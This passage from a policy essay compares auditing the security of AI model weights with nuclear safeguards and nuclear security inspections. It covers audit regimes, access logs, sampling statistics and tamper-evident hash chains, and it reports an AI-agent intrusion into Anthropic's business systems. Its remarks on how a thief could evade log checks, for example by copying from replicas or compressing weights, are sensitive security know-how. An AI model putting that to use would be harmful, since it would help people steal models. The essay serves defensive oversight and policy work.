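The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer of the most capable models must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. For unreleased models, the developer should keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights, and its systems should raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't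 manage.

That register is the closest equivalent in these rules to a nuclear inventory. A reviewer could check the log against it, but it would omit any unregistered copy, just as the inspectors' list omitted Iraq's undeclared uranium.

Developers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from them. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. This right to see records belongs to the regulator. The Act's evaluation provisions concern access to the model and its source code, so the Commission would probably have to request security logs as documents.

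Private evaluators depend on the Code's promise of "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. The developer and evaluator have to agree on it themselves, and the developer can choose another evaluator.

### The White House accord

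On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have four layers under the accord: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

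Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's main clauses. The external auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls monitor models' capabilities, including cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems. None of the four layers mentions people stealing the weights, so a company could fulfil the accord with an audit that didn't cover its weight-access log.

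The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

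On this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also gives them no right to see particular records, so their access will depend on each auditor's contract with the company it audits.

### What a security certificate rests on

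Technology companies already pay for many security audits. Two kinds are especially common, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer the results of both to business customers.

An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The client describes the system to be examined, lists its controls, and states that they meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

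ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, and chooses controls to deal with them. It has to explain its choices against a reference list of 93 controls. An outside body first reviews the documents and then checks on site that the organisation follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller checks in between.

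The auditor, rather than the client, normally chooses the sample and has to consider whether the list it comes from is complete, for example by watching an employee run the query that produces it. But the client decides what the audit covers, and the client's systems produce the list.

Suppose an auditor receives a list of 400 requests for access to sensitive systems and tests 25 of them. If one of the 400 was improper, the auditor has about a 6% chance of picking it. That is reasonable for checking whether the approval process generally works, but an auditor looking for one stolen model would need a different method.

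An audit's scope can matter more than its sample. A SOC 2 report might cover the service that customers use and leave out the research machines where staff train new models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may protect its public interface well while leaving its weight storage or training machines comparatively exposed, so an audit of the interface alone would make its security look much better than it is. They also report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

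### Auditors with a stake in the rules

Some firms that sell these audits have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them, or it might agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work.

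Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Her proposals would probably bring the firm business and put unaccredited competitors at a disadvantage. Another auditor makes the commercial argument openly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), saying that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones.

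The commercial firms' interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but the gap they describe is real, because the clause on external auditors calls for independence without defining it. Brundage and colleagues' paper also has contributors with something to gain, including staff of several organisations that evaluate AI models and two people from a company behind an AI certification scheme.

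### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should state how much they take on trust in every audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table gives their January 2026 estimates, which depended on further investment for the upper three levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditors assume | What they could still miss | Estimated readiness |
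|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | The areas they sample are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Problems elsewhere, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
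| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company may be trying to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion, and tampered hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels also differ in the records auditors see. At AAL-1 they rely on written statements and a little internal information. At AAL-2 they get samples of logs. In the earlier invented example, where an engineer copied a full model at 23:55 under a ticket for debugging three files, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have received only the developer's accurate but unhelpful summary. An AAL-2 auditor might have seen the log entry for the copy if the sample included it. An AAL-3 auditor would have had detailed logs and the authority to examine anything that looked odd, and at AAL-4 the logging system itself would reveal tampering.

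Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company that spends billions on computing.

They judge the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 auditors would need to account for a company's use of computing power well enough to notice an undisclosed training run, which is hard. They would also need to see sensitive material without being able to leak it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Companies also change their models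 constantly, and there is no agreement on how large a change should invalidate an audit's conclusion. AAL-4 adds inspections without notice, several audit teams that share no dependencies, and physical tests of the chips for tampering.

Some of these tools would be better at revealing secret training than theft. Copying a file takes hardly any computing power, so even a perfect record of what a company's chips did would not show that someone had copied the weights. To detect copying, auditors would depend on the logs and on controls over the places where the weights are stored.

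Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", which overstates what treaties achieve, given how little the IAEA can now verify in Iran. But they borrow a useful rule from financial auditing, that auditors should count a refusal of access against a company when it has no good reason to refuse. The IAEA's Board applied its own version of this rule to North Korea.

### Access to the model is not access to the log

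Most of the debate about outsiders' access to AI companies has concerned testing whether a model can do dangerous things, rather than auditing security. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. At the highest, they can examine its internals fully and train it further. Each higher level also gives evaluators more information about how the developer built and tested the model.

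The time reviewers get also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their own interpretation of the Code.

An evaluator with the highest of these levels of access could still not know who copied the weights last month, because the model's internals don't record that. So when a developer reports giving outsiders deep access, a reader has to ask whether that access was to the model or to the security records.

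Deep access to a model also creates a security risk, because the evaluator becomes another party from whom the model might be stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators, and identified seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and evaluators' accounts that stay open after the work is finished. They rated how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, and assigned countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both.

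The countermeasures follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a set date. Managed access at a nuclear site works in much the same way. Google, which supported the project, is among the companies that would have to let evaluators in. But the framework could help an evaluator argue for access as easily as it could help a developer refuse it. Once both sides agree which precautions make a particular kind of access safe, general security concerns become a less convincing reason to refuse it.

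Hurel and colleagues did not consider government regulators, and neither they nor Charnock and colleagues tried to design a review of weight-access logs. Such a review would be safer in one respect, because the reviewer wouldn't need the weights. But it would still reveal something about how the company's defences work, which would be useful to an attacker.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a new security company founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, tested part of the security of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, without an auditor's contract. Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just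 Hours*. The two companies disagreed about what the test had found.

The agents got in through another company's business software, under a programme in which Anthropic pays people who find weaknesses. In its draft report, Cathedral presented the result as a warning about how poorly the United States protects its most valuable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the programme's rules, and not been truthful about everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, includes both sides' accounts.

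Anthropic also said that Cathedral had tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It said the researchers had not reached the model weights or the code of its AI systems.

All of this may be true, since the agents entered through sales and personnel software, and a careful company would keep its weights well away from that. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, read Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said many companies struggle with this.

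But Stamos was reading one side's report, and most people had only press statements from two companies with a lot at stake. Anthropic markets itself on its reputation for safety. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and a case with a famous victim could raise its $1.4 billion valuation.

Logs could settle several of their disagreements. The times of the first alert and of Cathedral's report would show which came first. A list of the files the agents opened would show whether Cathedral had kept its access to the minimum. To check that nobody had reached the weights, a reviewer would need the weight-access log for those days and a way to confirm whether any path led from the business systems to the machines that store the weights. Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same weaknesses would be harder to check,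 because its value depends on how much the company was recording before Cathedral arrived.

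## How model weights differ from nuclear material

Anthropic was the victim when Cathedral's agents got into its business systems. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, inspectors check whether the state itself is diverting its uranium. Model weights differ from nuclear material in other ways too, and some of these differences rule out methods that work well on plutonium.

### Theft without a shortage

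A material balance can reveal the theft of plutonium because the theft leaves less in the store than the records show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the inventory still matches the records, and measuring it more precisely can't reveal the theft.

An auditor could count copies instead. If the storage system sends out 40 full copies in a day, or 72 terabytes, and the developer can name only 39 machines that received one, the other 1.8 terabytes are a kind of material unaccounted for. The cause may be innocent, such as a transfer that failed and restarted. But a thief could avoid this check by copying the model from one of the 39 machines, each of which holds a complete set of weights. The thief could also shrink the copy to 450 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, usually with some loss of quality.

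Stealing model weights is more like stealing Urenco's centrifuge designs than stealing plutonium. Urenco still had its drawings after Abdul Qadeer Khan copied them, so no inventory would have revealed the theft.

Seals and cameras carry over to model weights better than accountancy does, because they record access and movement. But they have to be more reliable for weights than for plutonium. Inspectors can measure plutonium again after a seal breaks, but nobody can tell from a file whether someone copied it while logging was off. The gap in the record may be permanent, like the one in the IAEA's count of Iranian centrifuges.

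The theft of a model also leaves less time to react. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, and a state would need at least a week to turn it into bomb parts. A thief with suitable machines could run a stolen model the same day. A review of the log a month later might show how the thief got in, but too late to stop anyone from using the model. Reviewers therefore need to test the defences as well as the records.

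### The developer as victim

A developer normally wants to keep its weights safe, so reviewers can expect more help than inspectors got in Iraq or North Korea. False reports are also more likely to be honest mistakes. A government that hides uranium knows it has done so, but a developer may not know that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights.

A well-intentioned developer can still give an unreliable account. Customers, investors and regulators prefer companies with strong security, so the developer has reason to describe its defences favourably and to say little if it discovers a theft. Its employees may also have their own motives, and the thief could be an administrator who can edit the log.

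Governments deal with this kind of threat through nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and plants from thieves and saboteurs. It is a separate field from safeguards, and the IAEA has much less power in it.

### Advice by invitation

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987. According to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, states argued during the negotiations that protection was a domestic matter. The original convention therefore covered only material in international transport, and it "does not provide for inspections". An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended coverage to material and plants inside each country. But the Arms Control Association notes that the amendment includes no way to verify that states carry out their new duties and no penalties if they don't.

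GAO, the US Congress's audit office, points out in *Nuclear Security* (2019) that the IAEA's statute doesn't explicitly include nuclear security in the agency's mission. Member states disagree about how much the agency should do on security, and its staff respond to requests for help as they arrive.

The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* describes one form of help, an advisory mission. The host state requests the mission, chooses which of five subjects it will cover (computer security is one) and confirms the team members. The experts stay for about two weeks, and the state receives a confidential report about two months later. Any follow-up is voluntary. The IAEA completed 100 missions in 60 countries between 1996 and 2023, fewer than four a year, compared with about 3,000 safeguards verifications a year.

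IPPAS missions can help a government that wants to improve its nuclear security. Finland has hosted three and drew on the latest findings when revising its nuclear law. The United States, which has its own inspectors, has requested two, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But outsiders learn little from the missions. Even the database of good practices is open only to governments' designated contacts, as the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) explains.

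The United States has supplied nuclear material to other countries under agreements that give it no specific right to check how well they guard it. American teams made 55 visits with the hosts' permission between 1994 and 2010, and GAO found that the hosts met international security guidelines only about half the time. In a later review, GAO identified 11 key sites that American officials had not visited to check security in more than 20 years. Those sites held over 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is at least 28 significant quantities even if the enrichment was only 20%.

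Most private audits of AI companies resemble an IPPAS mission, because the client chooses the reviewers and the scope and receives the report.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

National regulators can do much more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a nuclear plant's operator or order the plant to shut down. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 security inspections in 2025. Operators also report figures on how reliably their intrusion alarms work, and inspectors check that these figures are accurate and complete.

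In 2025, inspectors completed 26 cybersecurity reviews at power plants and made 41 findings, two-thirds of all their security findings at those plants. They also completed 53 reviews of changes to security plans and found nothing wrong. The two kinds of review are too different for a strict comparison, and nearly all the findings were minor. But the operators had already been through one round of cybersecurity inspections, and inspectors still found problems in the second.

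The NRC also stages mock attacks. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios that target the weaknesses they found, with help from serving special forces soldiers. A mock enemy with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One team of guards tries to stop the attackers while another protects the real plant. At the two American fuel factories that handle weapons-usable uranium, the attackers may try to steal the uranium instead. Of 33 exercises in 2025, the NRC judged two ineffective and one marginal.

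*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes how the industry reacted to an earlier version of these tests. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the guards could not stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the operators had strengthened security beforehand. Under pressure from the industry, the NRC ended the programme that summer, then reinstated it after staff leaked their objections to the press. Operators next proposed to run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made that politically difficult, and in 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run the exercises.

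The operators are now getting much of what they wanted. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the regulator will run its own exercises until 2028 and then observe a single operator-run exercise. It will also inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. Two months after that decision, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations for improving the cybersecurity inspections.

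According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the new approach has the same basic goals but uses about half the resources. NRC official Jeremy Groom argues in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that operators know their plants better than the regulator does and can make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom thinks will encourage both sides to learn instead of trying to win. Lyman objects that operators will have a conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the new exercises to professional wrestling.

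Groom is right that inside knowledge improves a test, but an operator can share that knowledge without running the exercise. The results from the 1990s also support Lyman's position, since nearly half the plants failed a test they had prepared for.

A mock theft would be a good way to test the access log for model weights. Testers could try to copy a dummy file the size of a real model, with the auditor or regulator choosing the target and date. The testers would know exactly what they had taken and when, so a reviewer could check whether the log had recorded it. Nuclear inspectors have no equally direct way to test whether a state's declaration is complete.

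### Between safeguards and nuclear security

| | Safeguards | Nuclear security | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely thief | The state itself | Outsiders or employees | Outsiders or employees |
| What the inspected party may hide | Undeclared material and plants | Weak protection | Weak protection, or a theft it has discovered |
| Reviewers' right to enter | Treaty | National law for regulators, invitation for the IAEA | Mostly contract |
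| Evidence of a loss | Missing material | Missing material, alarms | Records of access, or a copy that turns up elsewhere |
| What the public learns | A yearly conclusion about most states | Summary results at most | Often only that an audit took place |

Weight security has the same purpose as nuclear security, but checking it is more like safeguards, because the reviewer relies heavily on the developer's own records. The resemblance is stronger if the developer has found a theft and wants to conceal it, since the reviewer then faces a deliberately false declaration.

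### Treaties, laws and pledges

States accept IAEA inspectors by treaty but can later shut them out, as Iran has done. Wasil (2024) warns in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that an international AI agency would also depend on governments to punish violations. For example, the UN Security Council failed to adopt stronger measures against Syria over chemical weapons because Syria had the support of Russia, which has a veto.

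Companies are easier to compel than states. A developer can't withdraw from its country's laws as North Korea withdrew from the NPT, and a national regulator doesn't need the Security Council's approval to fine it. But few laws yet give anyone a right to see security records, and a company that has only made a voluntary pledge can abandon it. A developer may also keep weights in several countries, some of them outside a given regulator's jurisdiction.

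A voluntary system can still be a useful start. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Inspections can also weaken, as the history of the mock attacks shows, especially when the inspected industry objects to the cost and memories of the last disaster fade.

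### What a reviewer could give away

A reviewer who learns how a developer protects its weights could become a source of that information for thieves. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq showed that information from inspections can reach people whose aims are quite different from the inspectors'.

Baker thinks governments have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to companies that don't want to reveal the location of a data centre. It is less convincing for security records, because a missile base is hard to attack even when its location is known, while a hacker could use a list of accounts that can read the weights to decide whose password to steal.

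NRC inspectors see the details of a plant's weaknesses, but the public learns only whether a finding was of very low significance or more serious. An AI reviewer could likewise publish a judgement without the evidence behind it. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence would matter more.

Staffing could make this harder. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University. A reviewer who has studied one company's defences may well receive a job offer from a competitor.

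### Audits that go out of date

A nuclear plant's walls and pipes stay in place for years, so an old inspection is still somewhat useful. A developer may move its weights to another data centre, or give a new service access to them, a few weeks after an audit. The auditor's conclusion would then apply only to the old arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

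Nuclear authorities rely partly on being told about changes. The IAEA requires updated design information, and the NRC has inspected changes to security plans. A developer could similarly tell its auditor before moving the weights or changing who can read them.

Digital records can also be checked more often than plutonium. A fuel factory usually takes stock only once a year, but software can compare an access log with a list of approved users every minute. International inspectorates already rely heavily on automatic equipment. In a database covering 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

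### Proposals to borrow from safeguards

Researchers have made several detailed attempts to apply nuclear verification to AI, mostly to training and computing hardware. Baker studies rules for training large models on thousands of specialised chips, with verification built into the chips. He argues that substantial preparation could reduce the problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority to a level that governments managed in nuclear arms control. By his count, the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures. Iran's case suggests a limit to that record, since a state can leave the strongest system and remain in a weaker one.

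Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared from undeclared uses of computing power, much as safeguards separate correctness from completeness. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
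- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, although cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They treat model theft mainly as a risk that verification might create, not as something verification is meant to detect. Whistleblowers might still reveal a theft, because an employee may know about a breach that the company has kept secret.

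In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for equivalents of 24 IAEA tools in model development and computing. Krawec considers a shared database of public information highly feasible and voluntary reporting by developers moderately so, but rates the feasibility of a compulsory inventory as low because no international body has the power to demand it. That inventory would list a data centre's chips, memory, storage units and cooling systems. It would show where a developer could store its weights, but not how many copies the developer had or who had opened them.

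Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new treaty organisation that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked suspicious. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger the right to a challenge inspection. The trigger would be automatic because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally.

Focusing on hardware makes sense because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, which makes them more like uranium than files are. But this focus does little to address the copying of weights.

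### The case against the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, think the comparison fails even for chips. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they first argue that AI has uses across the whole economy and is not itself a weapon. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important political use is the bomb.

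They also argue that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, because a few companies dominate their production. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the need for advanced chips. Anyone who has the knowledge or the software can copy it indefinitely.

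Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

In their view, the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. If openly available models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, restricting the best ones achieves much less. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and follow the example of bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

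This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but a weaker one against security audits, which check only whether a company is protecting the files it says it is protecting. Until someone copies or releases a closed model's weights, others can get them only through the company. However, there is less reason to guard an old model closely once anyone can download an equally capable one.

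AI audits modeled on a different regulator would still face the problem of access. FDA inspectors visit drug factories and read the manufacturers' own test records, and they too have to decide whether those records are true and complete.

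## Weight-access logs: summaries, samples or the full record

A reviewer of weight security has to make the same decision about a developer's access log. Suppose a developer's log grows by a million entries a year. Automated services create 994,000 of them, mostly by loading models onto the machines that serve customers, and people create the other 6,000. The March entries include those from the earlier example, in which Engineer K copied a full model just before midnight under a ticket for debugging three files, and an administrator switched off the logging 25 minutes later.

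A developer might tell a reviewer that nobody copied the model weights without authorisation last year. The reviewer could accept this statement, check part of the weight-access log, or read all of it. No published audit appears to have compared these options on a real log, so anyone ranking them has to reason from the nuclear cases and from experiments on other kinds of record.

### Making the claim testable

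"Without authorisation" could mean many things. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says that before anyone opens a record, an auditor and a company should agree on the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao is writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails, but the list suits weight security equally well.

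The developer's claim might then become: "Between 1 January and 31 December, every copy of a full model fell within an approval that a second person gave beforehand, naming the files and the destination." Engineer K's copy doesn't meet this standard, because ticket 4410 named three files and K copied 96. If the approval records are complete and no other approval covers the copy, this one entry disproves the claim.

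Proving the claim true is much harder. Zhao shows why by imagining two versions of events that leave identical records. In one, every copy had an approval, and in the other, someone made an extra copy without approval and the log omitted it. A reviewer who reads only the developer's records has no way to tell the two apart. The reviewer needs a record that the developer's staff did not write and could not change.

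Sometimes an auditor cannot determine whether a claim is true. If a storage failure erased a week of approvals, a copy of the weights made that week may still have been properly approved. Zhao would have the auditor report that the claim is undecidable, name the missing record, and treat its loss as a separate failing.

### Five ways to show a reviewer the log

| Arrangement | Falsehoods it can expose | What the reviewer learns | Nuclear counterpart |
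|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | None by itself | Almost nothing | A declaration that nobody inspects |
| Summary prepared by the developer | Totals that don't add up or that conflict with known facts | What the developer chooses to tell | A state's reports to Vienna, without the plant's books |
| Summary plus entries the reviewer picks | False or misleading accounts of those entries | Details of the chosen accesses | Cans that inspectors choose at random and measure |
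| Reviewer's own queries on the full log, at the developer's premises | Contradictions anywhere in the log, and some gaps | Potentially everything in the log | The South African plant records that the IAEA team studied on the spot |
| Copy collected independently as events occur | Later changes to the log, and any omitted access that the collector observed | Potentially everything, as it happens | IAEA cameras and electronic seals |

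A signed statement makes a particular person responsible for it, and it may become useful later if other evidence contradicts it, but only if it is specific. Inspectors could disprove Iraq's description of Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but a promise of "robust security" would be too vague to disprove.

A summary stating that all 6,000 staff accesses in a year had approvals depends on 6,000 judgements like the one about ticket 4410, made by a person or a program. The reader can't see those judgements. Reviewers can still use such a summary honestly if they report how weak it is as evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a completed checklist, and METR assessed where the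 evidence was strong and where it was limited.

When the reviewer picks the entries, the developer no longer controls which ones are examined. But the developer must fix the contents of the log before it learns the reviewer's choice, or it could alter the chosen entries first. The "mailbox" at enrichment plants works on the same principle. The reviewer should also ask for the entries on either side of each chosen one, because they can change how it reads. Engineer K's copy, for example, looks much more worrying next to the entry showing that logging stopped.

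With the full log, the reviewer can ask questions that the developer did not anticipate, such as which accounts were still reading weights after their owners had left the company. The reviewer must make sure the software is searching the real log, and will probably need staff who can explain it, as the IAEA team needed the South African operators. The old entries must also still exist. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding in which a company had deleted important data under its normal retention rules before investigators could use it.

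A reviewer could collect an independent copy of the log in two ways. The developer's logging software could send each entry to the reviewer's server as soon as it writes it. The developer could then no longer change an entry unnoticed, but both copies would lack any access that the software never recorded. Or the reviewer's own equipment could observe activity directly, for example by monitoring the traffic leaving the storage machines. IAEA cameras work this way, filming the fuel whether or not the operator reports moving it. Under "continuous inspection", the IAEA also witnesses key operations and records operating data, though an inspector need not always be present.

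Companies already give auditors statements and summaries, and auditors who write SOC 2 reports pick samples of access requests. Samples and full records have less of a track record in weight security. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors detailed logs only at AAL-3, a level they judged not yet feasible.

### Drawing entries from a million

Suppose ten of the million entries are false. The formula that tells inspectors how many cans to measure also gives the number of entries a reviewer must draw for a 90% chance of including at least one false one:

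n = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 206,000

That is about a fifth of the log. Checking that many entries at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A sample of 1,000 entries would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of including a false one, and a sample of 25 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance. If only one entry were false, the reviewer would have to draw 900,000 entries.

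A reviewer may draw a false entry without recognising it, so the IAEA glossary calculates the probabilities of drawing and recognising one separately, then combines them. If the reviewer would recognise a false entry only half the time, perhaps because someone had also forged a plausible ticket, the chance of detecting at least one in a sample of 206,000 drops from 90% to about 66%.

Computers remove most of the time pressure that makes nuclear inspectors sample. If each entry is a kilobyte, a year's log is about a gigabyte, and an ordinary laptop can check every entry against a simple rule in minutes. For example, a rule that a second person must approve each copy in advance, naming every file, would flag Engineer K's copy immediately.

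Software can check a weight-access log against an approval only if the approval lists the files in a form that software can compare with the log. A free-text note such as "debug three files" is not enough. The same problem affects AI agents. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard requires their logs to record the action requested but not details that approvals often depend on, such as the recipient of an email.

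Checking every entry also produces false alarms. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptably low false-alarm rate for a statistical test. If a rule wrongly flagged 1% of a million log entries a year, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, or about 27 a day. At 0.1% there would still be about 19 a week. Reviewers may not have time to check every alarm, so they may have to sample the alarms instead of the entries. They would also have to make judgments that no rule can settle, such as whether "maintenance" was a good enough reason to switch off the logging.

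Reviewers could save effort by concentrating on the staff entries, since one person could read all 6,000 in about 50 hours. But if a thief had taken control of an automated service, the theft would be logged among the other 994,000 entries, where one more read of the model looks normal.

Whether inspectors read a sample of the log or all of it, they cannot find an access that was never recorded, such as a copy made during the 40 minutes without logging. Inspectors' samples missed Iraq's undeclared uranium for the same reason.

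### Logs that reveal later changes

A developer can make its log "tamper-evident", which means that later changes can be detected. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

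fingerprint 500 = H(entry 500, fingerprint 499)

If someone edits entry 500, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint. Recalculating that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 501, so every later fingerprint would have to be recalculated too. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions and swapped entries, on logs of ten entries. The software detected all 500 attempts. Its fingerprints depended on a secret key, so an attacker without the key could not calculate valid new ones.

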